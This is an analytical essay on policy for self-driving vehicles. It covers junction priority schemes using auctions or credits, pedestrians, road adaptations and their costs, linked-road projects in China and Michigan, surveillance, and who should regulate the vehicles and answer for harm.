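Mladenović, McPherson and Abbas, in *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?*, propose that users choose one of ten priority levels for a whole trip and spend credits on it. Everyone starts with the same number of ordinary credits and cannot exchange them for money. The car adjusts the chosen level for physical conditions. If a lorry is coming downhill, a car is on level ground and their users chose the same level, the lorry goes first because stopping it wastes more energy. In the example, the worker chooses a high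 level and the commuter a low one. The bus goes first if its level reflects the number of passengers, which was an option in an earlier scheme by Mladenović and Abbas.

| Rule | First | Waits 5 seconds | Waits 10 seconds | Total waiting (person-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Commuter | Bus | Worker | 260 |
| Auction | Commuter | Worker | Bus | 505 |
| Equal credits for each vehicle | Worker | Commuter | Bus | 505 |
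| Priority levels, with bus passengers counted | Bus | Worker | Commuter | 15 |

The last rule produces the least waiting because it counts the bus passengers, but the other rules could count them too. For example, if each passenger contributed one credit, the bus would outbid everyone under the third rule. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* reports an average of about 1.4 passengers per Waymo trip in California, so a full bus carries as many people as 36 robotaxis.

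Mladenović and colleagues reject total waiting time as the measure of a good system, because the same delay can be harmless to one person and disastrous for someone on the way to hospital. Their argument supports letting the worker pass the commuter, but it's a weaker reason to hold up the bus, which may be carrying several people who are also late for work.

A ten-second delay is trivial at one junction, but a bus that went last each time at 20 junctions would lose more than three minutes. That would give passengers who could afford a car another reason to stop taking the bus.

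### Should money buy priority?

The case for charging for priority is that people know best how urgent their own trips are, but have a reason to exaggerate if priority is free. A price discourages exaggeration, and no official has to judge whether a job interview matters more than a school play. Sparrow and Howard (2020), in *Make way for the wealthy?*, note that many transport economists favour allocating road space by price. Drivers in some cities can already pay to use a faster lane, and air passengers pay for quicker routes.

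Prices can also spread traffic out. In Vasirani and Ossowski's scheme, each junction sets a minimum price and updates it with this formula:

*p*(next) = *p* × (1 + *z*/*s*)

Here *s* is the ideal number of vehicles from one approach, and *z* is how far demand exceeds it. If *s* is 20 and 25 vehicles are waiting to cross, a price of 10 cents rises to 12.5. If demand stayed that high for ten rounds, the price would reach 93 cents. Drivers who see the price may choose another road.

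*Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results of auctioning priority at junctions. At a single junction, higher bidders waited less, but the average delay was longer than under first come, first served. Across a simulated network based on Madrid, the auction scheme with changing prices produced shorter average journeys. But this comparison favoured the auction, because drivers in the first-come simulation chose routes as if the roads were empty. Some of the improvement probably came from telling drivers in the auction simulation where traffic was heavy, which a city could do without selling priority.

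The main objection is that a bid reflects wealth as well as urgency. If the commuter earns 100 dollars an hour and the worker earns 18, the commuter's 60 cents is about 22 seconds' pay, while the worker loses despite bidding 20 cents, which is 40 seconds' pay. McPherson and Mladenović (2014), in *Ethical Principles for the Design of Next-Generation Traffic Control Technology*, point out that a rich person going to buy groceries could outbid a poor person rushing to hospital. They suggest giving part of the winning payment to the lowest bidder, but half of the commuter's 60 cents would come to 0.6 cents for each bus passenger.

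Sparrow and Howard also object to what the arrangement would mean socially, comparing it to the old expectation that commoners should step aside for nobles. They argue that people mostly meet on the road as equals, even if some drive much better cars. A toll lane usually leaves other lanes free to use, whereas an auctioned junction may be the only way through.

Santos and colleagues think that a junction auction with no free crossing would violate freedom of movement under Spanish law. They suggest a maximum price and a free crossing after a stated wait, or a free alternative route. With these changes, people who can't pay would not be shut out, but the rich would still wait less every day.

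Credits deal better with the objection about wealth. If two people each receive 20 credits a week and going first takes 2, each can go first ten times, whatever they earn. This fits Mladenović and colleagues' view that access should be equal over the whole network, even though somebody must wait at each junction. But people might trade credits for money unofficially, or use them badly because the system is unfamiliar. The proposal therefore limits hoarding and sets a minimum charge for travel. It also gives people separate emergency credits, with more for those likely to need them, and includes checks against misuse.

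Software could also consider whose turn it is, without asking users to bid. *Fair and Safe* (2025) includes a measure of how often each vehicle has recently had priority, so that no vehicle keeps getting it. This is simpler for passengers but doesn't account for the worker's shift.

A charge based on time and distance can discourage driving on busy streets without selling priority at junctions. The best rule at a junction is that emergency vehicles go first, then buses according to how many people they carry, and then everyone else in turn. Credits for urgent trips are worth testing as an addition to this rule, but an auction gives up too much equality for a benefit that other methods can largely provide.

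### Pedestrians and cyclists send no request

The auction scheme assumes that every vehicle can communicate with the intersection manager. Pedestrians send no requests, so the basic booking system would count 30 people waiting at the kerb as zero. The problem gets worse as the system becomes more efficient, because closely spaced cars leave no natural gaps for people to cross. Someone walking at 1 metre a second needs 15 seconds to cross a 15-metre road, and an older person may need longer.

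Requiring people to request a crossing by phone would exclude many children and anyone whose battery had died. Sensors or a push button could send the request instead, and the manager could keep the crossing clear until everyone had crossed. There should also be a maximum wait, since sensors miss some people. Dresner and Stone's system can imitate a traffic light and handle human drivers, so it could include a regular crossing period. Cyclists would need wider time slots than self-driving cars because they can't time their arrival to a fraction of a second.

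Road rules already favour cars. MIT Media Lab's *A Future-Forward Proposal for a System of Streets and Autonomous Vehicles* explains that American drivers must yield to pedestrians on a crossing but not necessarily to those waiting beside it. It proposes road tests of whether a self-driving car stops for someone waiting to cross and gives way to shared transport. Cities could use these tests now, without building a booking system.

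### What has been tested outside simulation

Dresner and Stone tested their original system only in simulation. In 2010 Stone and other researchers at the University of Texas sent one real self-driving car through a junction where the other vehicles were virtual. The test showed that a physical car could follow a booking, but not that the system was safe with pedestrians and dozens of real cars.

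The evidence for auctions at junctions also comes from simulations. Researchers have tested credits on people, but online rather than on roads. In *Karma: An Experimental Study* (2024), by Ezzat Elokda and colleagues, participants competed repeatedly for a resource that they needed more urgently at some times than at others. Credits improved the overall result even though participants had no training with them, and worked especially well when urgent needs were rare and bidding was simple. This partly addresses the worry about unfamiliarity, although choosing a bid on a screen is easier than deciding how much a whole journey matters.

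Simpler forms of priority have long been used on real streets. Fire engines can change traffic lights in many cities, and some lights stay green longer for an approaching bus. Nobody appears to have opened a public junction where ordinary cars compete for slots with money or credits.

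## Should roads be rebuilt for self-driving cars, and who should pay?

Most roads don't need rebuilding for self-driving cars. Waymo's cars achieved their safety record on ordinary streets, and the cheapest improvements, such as clearer road markings and accurate notice of roadworks, also help human drivers. Several plans for helping self-driving cars would need new equipment, including junctions where cars book a time to cross. Equipment that only self-driving cars can use is harder to justify, and the companies that run the cars should pay for it.

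### Changing the car or changing the road

If a self-driving car has trouble detecting a faded lane line, the company that makes it can improve the car's perception software, or the city can repaint the line. Better software works wherever the car goes, and the company pays for it. New paint helps every maker's cars and most human drivers, but only on that street and until it fades.

Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that developers would rather talk about what their cars can do than about what the cars need, such as certain types of road, a network connection and particular behaviour from other people. Stilgoe and Mladenović expect governments to rewrite rules and rebuild streets in favour of some road users. Changes that protect pedestrians, like those Britain had recently made, may add uncertainty that makes driving harder for the cars.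 Decisions about markings or crossings can therefore also determine who gets to use the street.

The main reason to adapt the car rather than the road is that no city can keep its roads perfect, and a car that is safe only on a perfect road isn't safe. Snow covers signs and crews move cones. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script. But changes to the road can give a car information that its own sensors can't, such as warning of a closure beyond the next bend.

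### What the changes involve and cost

Wider road markings are among the cheapest ways to adapt roads for self-driving cars. The 2023 edition of the American manual on signs and markings recommends freeway lines at least 6 inches wide to support driving automation. Widening a line from 4 inches to 6 takes 50% more paint. Wider lines should also help older people who drive at night.

Road crews can give digital notice of roadworks by entering the place and times of a closure in a shared format, which cars use to plan routes around it. The main cost is staff time. In May 2026 a Waymo took a passenger through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). A digital notice might have sent the car another way. But crews sometimes move cones without updating the notice, so cars must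 still be able to detect a closed lane themselves.

A linked traffic signal broadcasts its colour and the time until it changes. Cameras, radar or lidar on a pole can also detect people and send their positions to approaching cars. The best safety argument for linked roads is that a sensor on a pole may detect a child behind a parked van before any car can. The *National Connected Vehicle Field Infrastructure Footprint Analysis*, published in 2014 by an association of American state highway agencies, put the average cost of a roadside radio at about $17,600, or about $51,600 in total if the junction also needed a better data link and signal controller. The radio would need a backup battery to keep working when a power cut turned the signals off.

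A dedicated lane for self-driving cars can burden other drivers more than it burdens the builder. Suppose each lane of a three-lane road can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and demand is 5,400 an hour. If a city reserves one lane for self-driving cars and they make up a tenth of the traffic, 540 vehicles an hour use that lane. The other 4,860 have to share two lanes that can carry only 3,600 an hour. The reserved lane has unused capacity until self-driving cars make up about a third of the traffic.

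Pick-up bays use kerb space that would otherwise hold parked cars. A parking space that earns $5 an hour for 12 hours brings in $60 a day. If 200 vehicles a day stop there instead, a fee of 30 cents per stop would replace that income. Bays with a level kerb would help wheelchair users, and cities should let taxis and accessible minibuses use them too.

### China's linked cities

China has gone furthest in adapting roads for self-driving cars. In January 2024 five ministries invited cities to test "vehicle-road-cloud integration", and in July they chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials running to 2026. Roadside sensors send data to a shared computing platform, which combines it, warns cars about hazards and can adjust traffic signals.

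In a 2024 tender, Beijing planned to spend about 9.94 billion yuan on about 6,050 junctions, or roughly 1.64 million yuan (230,000 dollars) each. That is more than four times the American estimate, but the Beijing figure covers much more than a radio and a data link.

There is little public evidence of what the money has achieved. No published evaluation appears to compare crashes at equipped junctions with crashes at similar junctions without the equipment. The number of equipped junctions shows how much a city has built, but it is a poor measure of safety. Wuhan was one of the chosen cities, and Apollo Go's cars still stalled there in large numbers in March 2026. Roadside sensors can warn a car about a hidden pedestrian, but they don't fix a fault in a company's own system.

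### Interstate 94 in Michigan

The best-known American project is a 39-mile stretch of Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. The Michigan Department of Transportation chose a private company, Cavnue, to develop it after a competitive tender in 2020. The aims include better safety, better road surfaces and more use of public transport.

The Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Pilot Project FAQs* describes the project's first stage, a three-mile pilot in the left lane of westbound I-94. Flexible posts separate this lane from the middle one so that engineers can test vehicles outside busy hours. Cavnue paid for the design, permits and construction, and put up poles with cameras, radar and radios, according to Roads & Bridges' *Michigan DOT Initiates Smart Highway Pilot Testing*. Everyone except drivers of heavy trucks may use the lane. At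 first the equipment sent data about traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles to the state, and Axios' *First look* (2024) reports that it will later send advice directly to vehicles.

The pilot opened in spring 2024, and the Michigan Department of Transportation expected it to end in December 2025. Meanwhile, Cavnue (2024) announced a commercial agreement with the state for the whole corridor, and Cavnue (2025) announced that federal officials had found the larger project would have no significant environmental impact. Neither the company nor the state appears to have published results showing whether the pilot reduced crashes or delays.

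The plan for the full corridor would equip an existing lane instead of adding one. All cars could use it at first, but the state might later restrict it to connected and automated vehicles, according to *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*. Opening the lane to everyone avoids wasting space while few cars have the equipment. A later restriction would take the lane away from drivers of older cars, who are often poorer, so the state should make that decision separately and publish the pilot's results first.

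### Should pedestrians change their behaviour?

A city can also try to make streets more predictable by changing how people behave. In 2018, a reporter asked Andrew Ng whether self-driving cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could do so at a crossing, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He proposed that companies and government together ask people to be "lawful and considerate".

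Ng defended the idea in the Los Angeles Times (2018) by noting that people learned not to stand on railway tracks and that drivers take extra care near school buses. He had a commercial interest, since he ran a fund that invested in AI companies, including the self-driving start-up Drive.AI.

In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, and that they are offering something different if everybody else must change first. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the Los Angeles Times that if safety requires keeping the cars away from everyone else, we already have trains. Brooks also argues that if governments could change behaviour by asking, they could ask people not to drive drunk and save thousands of lives immediately. He says this would prevent half of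 American road deaths, but the usual official figure is about 30 per cent.

Ng is right that no car can stop for somebody who jumps out a metre ahead, and that traffic already depends on people following some rules. But his railway comparison is weak, because people can usually avoid the tracks but not the street outside their home. The request also puts the burden on bystanders, who may never ride in the cars. Brooks expects cities and people to adapt over decades, but he objects to treating that adaptation as a quick way to make unfinished cars safe.

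Public campaigns may do some good. The Los Angeles Times mentions German campaigns that began in the 1960s, and pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to under 500 in 2016, though safer cars, lower speeds and better emergency care probably explain much of the fall. Companies can also make self-driving cars easier for pedestrians to understand. Drive.AI painted its cars bright orange and gave them screens that could show a pedestrian that the car was waiting for them to cross.

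### How jaywalking became an offence

Pedestrians have been asked to make way for a new kind of vehicle before. Norton (2007) writes in *Street Rivals* that in 1910 most Americans thought of the street as a public space for anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others. Children played there, and people crossed wherever they liked. When cars began killing many people, the public mostly blamed the drivers.

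In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Norton argues that the industry learned from this fright, more than from anything else, that it had to change people's idea of what streets were for.

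The word "jaywalker" was one of the industry's tools. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was somebody too ignorant to walk properly in a city. In 1920, safety campaigners in San Francisco hauled pedestrians into mock street courts. Boy Scouts elsewhere handed out cards telling people they had been jaywalking, and in New York a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown. The industry also ran a news service that collected accident reports from newspapers and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. Before the first reports arrived, the man behind the service was already saying that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

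In January 1925, Los Angeles passed an ordinance that kept downtown pedestrians to marked crossings and made them obey signals. Police at first blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, because ridicule worked better. A national conference based a model law on the ordinance in 1927–28, as ITS International explains, and state and city laws across the country followed that model.

Norton's history supports Ng's claim that people can adapt to new vehicles, but it also shows that people who sold or drove cars spent years pressing pedestrians to adapt, and that pedestrians gave up much of the street. Some of the change would probably have happened anyway, because walking among fast cars was dangerous. This history is a reason to be suspicious when a self-driving car company wants the law to make pedestrians easier to predict. Some places are now relaxing their jaywalking laws. Since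 2023, police in California have been able to stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

### The crossing game

Cautious cars could reverse the outcome of the 1920s. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a pedestrian crossing in front of a car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table shows invented payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second. A crash counts as a loss of 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, for the pedestrian.

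| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −10 | −10,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |

The pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way, and neither wants a crash. If the pedestrian thinks one driver in 10,000 is drunk or looking at a phone and won't stop, crossing carries an expected loss of 1,000 seconds. Waiting takes 10 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 100 million times, the expected loss from crossing falls to a tenth of a second, and the pedestrian walks out.

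Pedestrians stepping out in front of self-driving cars could slow traffic considerably. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 500 metres in 50 seconds. If five groups of pedestrians each stop it for 10 seconds, the trip takes 100 seconds, twice as long. Millard-Ball thinks slower cars could encourage more people to walk and cycle. But he expects cars to cut in front of one another, for the same reason that pedestrians step out.

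The game leaves out some things that would restrain pedestrians. A car still needs room to brake, pedestrians can't always tell whether a human is driving, and many people dislike making others wait. But by 2018 some pedestrians had begun to "prank" Waymo's cars by repeatedly stepping in front of them.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that doesn't always yield to pedestrians. Its software decides every half-second whether to go slow or fast. As the vehicle and a pedestrian get closer, it becomes more likely to slow down, but there is always some chance it will carry on, which gives the pedestrian a reason to give way sometimes. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times and won 57 per cent of the contested moments.

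That figure doesn't show who would win on a real street, because the researchers moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The vehicle also travelled at only 0.2 metres a second, and a person aboard could stop it at any time. The volunteers behaved as though a collision were no worse than losing three seconds. They became more likely to give way as the vehicle approached, much as the model predicted, but the experiment provides little evidence about traffic at normal speeds.

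The method also raises an ethical problem, because a company that programmed its cars to risk hitting people to save time would be doing deliberately what human drivers do carelessly. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close may be enough of a threat. That is milder, but it would frighten slow-moving people the most. Their theory also predicts that a stronger player yields less and wins more often. Norton makes a similar point about the 1920s, when drivers' most persuasive claim to the road was that they could hurt anyone who disputed it.

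If self-driving cars always yield to pedestrians and traffic slows, passengers and companies will press for fences and tougher enforcement against jaywalking, which Millard-Ball describes as one possible response. The other is to design the busiest streets for walking and have cars drop people off at the edge of the walking area.

Fences can waste more time than they save. Suppose a street has a crossing every 200 metres, and someone halfway between two of them wants to reach a shop directly opposite. A fence adds 200 metres to the walk, or 200 seconds at 1 metre a second. Crossing directly might hold up ten cars for 10 seconds each, which, with 1.4 people per car, is a total delay of 140 person-seconds. Fences make sense on fast roads, where a mistake is often fatal, but on a shopping street it is better for cars to go slowly. MIT Media Lab would go further and rewrite right-of-way laws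 so that private self-driving cars yield to pedestrians, cyclists and shared transport.

### Wearing out two roads

A fleet's choice of route also affects how quickly roads need repair. Gilbert models this by giving each stretch of road a quality score that falls whenever a car uses it. At zero, the road closes for a week of repairs. Cars prefer good roads, where they hit fewer potholes and have fewer near-collisions. (His formula makes a trip more costly as quality rises, which must be a slip, because he says the cars choose the best roads.)

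Suppose two parallel roads have condition scores of 10 and 8, each loses one point per 1,000 trips, and the fleet makes 1,000 trips a day. If every car takes the better road, they all use the first road until its score falls to 8. After that they alternate, because each trip wears down one road and leaves the other in slightly better condition by comparison. Both roads wear out on day 18, and there is no way through for a week.

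The fleet could instead use up the first road and close it after day 10. During the week of repairs, the second road carries 7,000 trips and falls from 8 to 1, and the first road reopens just in time. This works only because the second road can outlast the repairs. At 1,200 trips a day, it would need to carry 8,400 trips that week and would fail before the first road was ready.

The staggered plan doesn't make the average ride any rougher. Under both plans, the cars use each road from its starting score down to zero, so the average score over the 18,000 trips is about 4.6. But under the staggered plan, the people living on the first road get all the traffic for ten days, and a city should spread that burden by rotating which road goes first.

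Real road agencies have the better option of repairing roads before they fail. Gilbert suggests that fleets could report damage and help cities plan the work. His model is also more relevant to lorries than to robotaxis. By a common engineering rule of thumb, road wear rises with the fourth power of axle weight, so a 10-tonne axle does about 10,000 times as much damage as a 1-tonne axle.

### Who should pay?

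Whether to rebuild roads for self-driving cars, and who should pay, depends on who benefits. Suppose a city of 500,000 households spends $20 million a year on roadside equipment for self-driving cars. Vehicles drive 4 billion miles there each year. Robotaxis drive 80 million of those miles and provide 10 million rides, an average of 8 miles per ride, including driving without passengers.

| How the city raises the money | Household driving 10,000 miles a year | Household without a car | Each robotaxi ride |
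|---|---|---|---|
| General tax of $40 per household | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Charge of 0.5 cents a mile on every vehicle | $50 | $0 | 4 cents |
| Fee of 25 cents a mile on robotaxi companies | $0 | $0 | $2 |

With a general tax, people who never use self-driving cars subsidise those who do. A distance charge is fairer to households without a car, but human drivers pay nearly all of it, and the equipment it funds may not help them. A company fee makes the users pay if the company adds it to fares.

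That fee also tests whether the equipment is worth its cost to passengers. If they would rather give up the service than pay two dollars more, it isn't, and the city needs to show that somebody else benefits enough to justify it. As companies will point out, the cost per ride would fall to 20 cents if they gave ten times as many rides. But if a city builds early and those rides never come, its taxpayers will have to cover the cost.

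Clearer markings and better crossings help nearly everyone, so general taxation should pay for them. A distance charge that rises steeply with axle weight should pay for repairs. In the United States, this would also raise money from electric robotaxis, which are not covered by the federal fuel tax. That tax comes to about 0.7 cents a mile for a petrol car that does 25 miles to the gallon. The congestion charge on time and distance could also pay for some of this work. Companies should pay for equipment that only their cars can use, and should not get control of the road in return.

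Cavnue paid to build the Michigan pilot, but a company that pays for a road normally expects to earn the money back, so private funding doesn't settle who ultimately pays. Residents should know before construction starts whether the company will earn it back through tolls, data or public payments.

### Rural and poor districts

Linked equipment costs much less per vehicle on busy roads. Equipment that costs $51,600 per junction and lasts ten years works out at about $14 a day. That is less than a tenth of a cent per vehicle at a junction used by 20,000 vehicles a day, but 7 cents on a country road used by 200. If self-driving cars came to depend on such equipment, rural people who can't drive might wait longest for a service that would help them a great deal.

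Poor city districts face a similar risk. Software that avoids potholes and faded lines will avoid streets the city has neglected, so the people who live there may get fewer rides as well as worse roads. If the city then relies on fleets to report damage, it will get the most reports about streets the cars already use. Boston had a related problem with Street Bump, an app that detected potholes from the movement of drivers' phones. The app was likely to get fewer reports from districts where fewer people had smartphones. Cities should survey all their streets themselves and use fleet reports only to supplement those surveys.

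### Dependence on one supplier

Replacing a company is expensive once it has equipped miles of road. Michigan chose Cavnue by competition, but Cavnue has since developed the design, the pilot and the plan for the full corridor. Axios describes Cavnue as a subsidiary of Alphabet's Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, and Alphabet also owns Waymo. There is no evidence that the road favours Waymo's cars, but a state shouldn't have to trust a corporate group to treat its own rivals fairly.

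Technology also changes faster than roads. The American cost estimate from 2014 was for a type of radio that the Federal Communications Commission decided in 2020 to phase out, so agencies that had bought the radios early had to plan to replace them. A state can limit this risk by owning the poles and the data, requiring open technical standards, and testing the equipment with cars from several makers. The cars should also be able to drive safely without the roadside equipment, in case a supplier fails or a storm cuts the link.

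### Cameras on poles and cars

A sensor that can detect a child behind a van can also record passers-by. In 2018 an opinion article in The Conversation warned that connected cars and roads would let governments follow people's journeys, change their routes or stop them from reaching a demonstration. The article exaggerates how private driving was, since phones and number-plate cameras already reveal many journeys. But the concern about control is reasonable, because a robotaxi passenger can't override an order sent to the car to stop or turn round.

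The Michigan Department of Transportation says it collected no personal data during the pilot. That is a good policy, but the cameras could record such data if the policy changed. A safer design would process the images on the pole, send cars only the positions and speeds of the people detected, and delete the video within seconds.

Cameras on the cars are harder to avoid. If 1,200 robotaxis each drove 150 miles a day in a city with 1,000 miles of streets, one would pass the average point 180 times a day, or once every eight minutes. San Francisco police told officers in a training document, which the news site Motherboard published in 2022, that self-driving cars record their surroundings continuously and could help with investigations.

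Footage from self-driving cars can identify a driver who hit someone and fled, and companies need some of it to investigate their own crashes, but they don't need to keep images of everyone their cars pass. Permits should require companies to delete routine footage within days, keep crash recordings for investigators, and blur bystanders before using video for training. Police should need a warrant for footage from a particular place and time, and companies should publish how many requests they receive.

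## Who should set the rules, and who answers for harm?

A national or state regulator should set the minimum safety rules for self-driving cars, and cities should decide how much of this traffic their streets can take. Companies know the cars best, but they have a financial stake in the rules. When a car hurts someone, its operator should pay without waiting for proof of fault. That protects victims better than an ordinary lawsuit, but it doesn't settle who was to blame or deal with small harms spread across a whole city.

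### Five possible rule-makers

Somebody has to decide how much a cyclist's risk counts and how many empty cars may circle a station. There are five main candidates:

| Rule-maker | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Knows their own wishes, but little about the software | Can accept risks for themselves, not for people outside the car | Gains by shifting risk to others |
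| Company | Knows most about the cars | Weak, since the people at risk didn't choose it | Earns its money from passengers |
| Expert body | Knows the engineering, law and ethics, but not each street | Gives reasons that anyone can check, but nobody elects it | Members may work for the industry |
| National or state regulator | Knows what companies report and what its investigators find | Answers to an elected government | May want to attract the industry |
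| City | Knows its streets, buses and fire crews | Answers to the people who live with the traffic | May favour residents over visitors, or protect its own bus fares |

The company's knowledge is the hardest to replace. A regulator that can't examine the software has to rely on the company's account of it, so any rule about driving also needs a rule about what the company must disclose.

### Letting owners choose

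In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose a dial that lets the user choose whom the car protects in an unavoidable crash. At one end the car puts its passengers first, at the other it puts everyone else first, and in the middle it treats them equally. The user would then be responsible for the choice, much as a driver is. The philosopher Jason Millar argues that an engineer shouldn't decide for a passenger whether to sacrifice the passenger's life, just as a doctor shouldn't decide for a patient whether to risk an operation.

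Millar's comparison works when the passenger accepts a risk, but not when the passenger passes that risk to a pedestrian, because patients don't get to shift their risks onto other people. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) add that free choice could leave even the passengers worse off. Suppose, in invented units, that each passenger faces a risk of 4 when every car is impartial. Making your own car selfish lowers your risk by 1, but if everyone else does the same, your risk rises by 2. Being selfish is better for you whatever others do, so everyone chooses it and ends up with a risk of 5. A binding rule that all cars be impartial would have kept everyone at 4.

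An owner could still have a setting that gives other people more protection than the law requires. But that setting is harder to justify if the passengers include someone else's child, and a robotaxi passenger has no obvious right to change the setting on a company's car for one trip.

### People who disagree but share a road

Himmelreich sees the choice of values as a political problem. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez take this further in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, using Himmelreich's example of someone who is late for a meeting and could pay to override some of the car's safety features. Whether to pay is a moral question for her, but whether anyone should have that option is a political question, because the answer affects everyone on the road.

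On this account, a moral question is about how I should treat other people's interests, while a political one is about how we should pursue our shared ends with the means we have. A community ranks its own ends, and politics is good when it succeeds in promoting them. People can therefore agree on a rule without first agreeing on a moral theory, as they already do with speed limits.

If the public sets the priorities, a town where most people travel by car could rank their time above cyclists' safety, and a policy that promoted that ranking would count as a success. Public decisions therefore need some limits that a majority can't remove, such as the German commission's ban on choosing victims by age or gender.

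Experts can inform such decisions, but they bring their own views of what counts as a harm. *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, List and colleagues, 2021) reports how a panel of 19 experts rated 13 harms and 8 benefits under four arrangements. The panel rated regulated fleets best, slightly ahead of regulated private cars and clearly ahead of unregulated ones. It attributed the most harms to today's traffic without self-driving cars. These ratings are judgements about imagined futures, and the panel saw the results of its first survey before answering the second.

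One of the 13 harms was crime linked to vehicles, including sexual assault by ride-hailing drivers or passengers. In the separate interviews by Dubljević and colleagues, working drivers pointed out that a driver can also protect passengers by stepping in or calling for help if one threatens another. In October 2026, a London Assembly committee reported that it had heard no convincing plan for passengers who face assault, coercion or a medical emergency in a driverless car (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

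### What 84 people in Britain wanted

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) asked members of the public about the safety standard in British law, that of a "careful and competent" human driver. Researchers held two workshops in each of three places, Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with one for drivers and one for non-drivers. The 84 participants heard from experts, sorted crash scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them.

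Participants wanted government to set the standard and an independent body to check it. They distrusted information straight from manufacturers and most trusted independent certification and real-world safety results. Many accepted "careful and competent" as the standard once they understood it meant better than average, though some found it too vague. One person suggested using the advanced driving test instead.

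Most drivers in the workshops thought that most British drivers already met the standard. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and they said they felt unsafe near traffic. A regulator that consulted only drivers would therefore get a more favourable view of human driving.

The study found that people trust government, but a government department paid for the research and the sample doesn't represent the country. The workshops dealt with how safely a car drives, and weren't designed to find out who should control routes, prices or the number of cars.

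### A public utilities commission

Gilbert would give those wider questions to a public utilities commission, the kind of body that oversees electricity or water companies in American states. He argues from the example of a stop sign, which helps cars cross a junction efficiently but also establishes what kind of junction it is and who may use it. He thinks a large fleet would shape the road in a similar way, and that companies are in effect building private roads without public planners deciding what the roads are for.

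He imagines a fleet that has served a suburb safely for years and wants to expand to the city centre, including its luxury shops. Businesses support the expansion. Planners worry that the service will undermine bus routes that poorer commuters need to reach work and buy groceries. The company then offers to take over the bus routes, but nobody knows whether the combined service would be affordable.

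Engineering cannot settle that dispute, because the parties disagree about what the service is for. Under Gilbert's proposal, designers would work out what the system can represent, transport planners would decide which effects to monitor, and the commission would supply the missing criteria after a public inquiry. The company would have to show residents how each technical option would change the city, so that they could accept or reject it.

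California already has such a commission, and its record is worrying. In August 2023, after hours of public comment and despite the city's objections, it voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. One of the three commissioners who voted in favour had been a lawyer for Cruise. A public hearing lets people speak without giving them any power over the result. Gilbert's commission would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, its own technical staff and a duty to answer the city's objections in writing. It should also grant only temporary permits, since a fleet's effects on buses would appear only after the decision.

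### The European expert group's 20 recommendations

In 2020 a group of independent experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its 20 recommendations cover three themes.

The first six concern safety. The cars should reduce physical harm overall, and no category of road user should end up at greater risk. Designers should prevent unsafe use, and authorities should set standards for tests on open roads. The group also wants to reduce inequalities between road users, so a car might have to give cyclists more room because a crash would hurt them more. In dilemmas, the car should follow the same principles for sharing risk as it does in ordinary driving. If a traffic rule conflicts with safety, lawmakers could change the rule, allow the car to break it or have a human decide.

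Nine recommendations deal with data and algorithms. They call for privacy, meaningful consent, protection for groups as well as individuals, and clear notice to passengers and pedestrians about what the cars record. Companies shouldn't discriminate in whom they serve. Algorithms should be less opaque, outsiders should audit them, and important datasets should be open to the public. The last recommendation is for public education and participation.

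The final five are about responsibility. The group recommends that governments and companies spell out everyone's duties, build a culture in which people take those duties seriously, and make sure someone can explain what a car did. It also separates a fair system for assigning blame from an effective system for compensating victims. This is its most useful idea, because victims need money long before investigators agree on who was at fault.

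The recommendations aren't binding and contain few numbers. They also include little about congestion or empty miles, so a company could follow all 20 and still cause heavy traffic in a city.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for each authorised car. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and a licensed operator takes responsibility for trips with nobody in charge. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false or incomplete safety information to the regulator.

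A car must be able to travel safely and legally by itself. In judging this, ministers will use a statement of safety principles, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) published in draft in June. The Act requires the statement to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. The ten draft principles say that the cars should:

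- obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably;
- make roads safer for everyone without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, and take care around the people most at risk;
- respond safely to emergency services, stay within their operating limits and suit the places where they drive.

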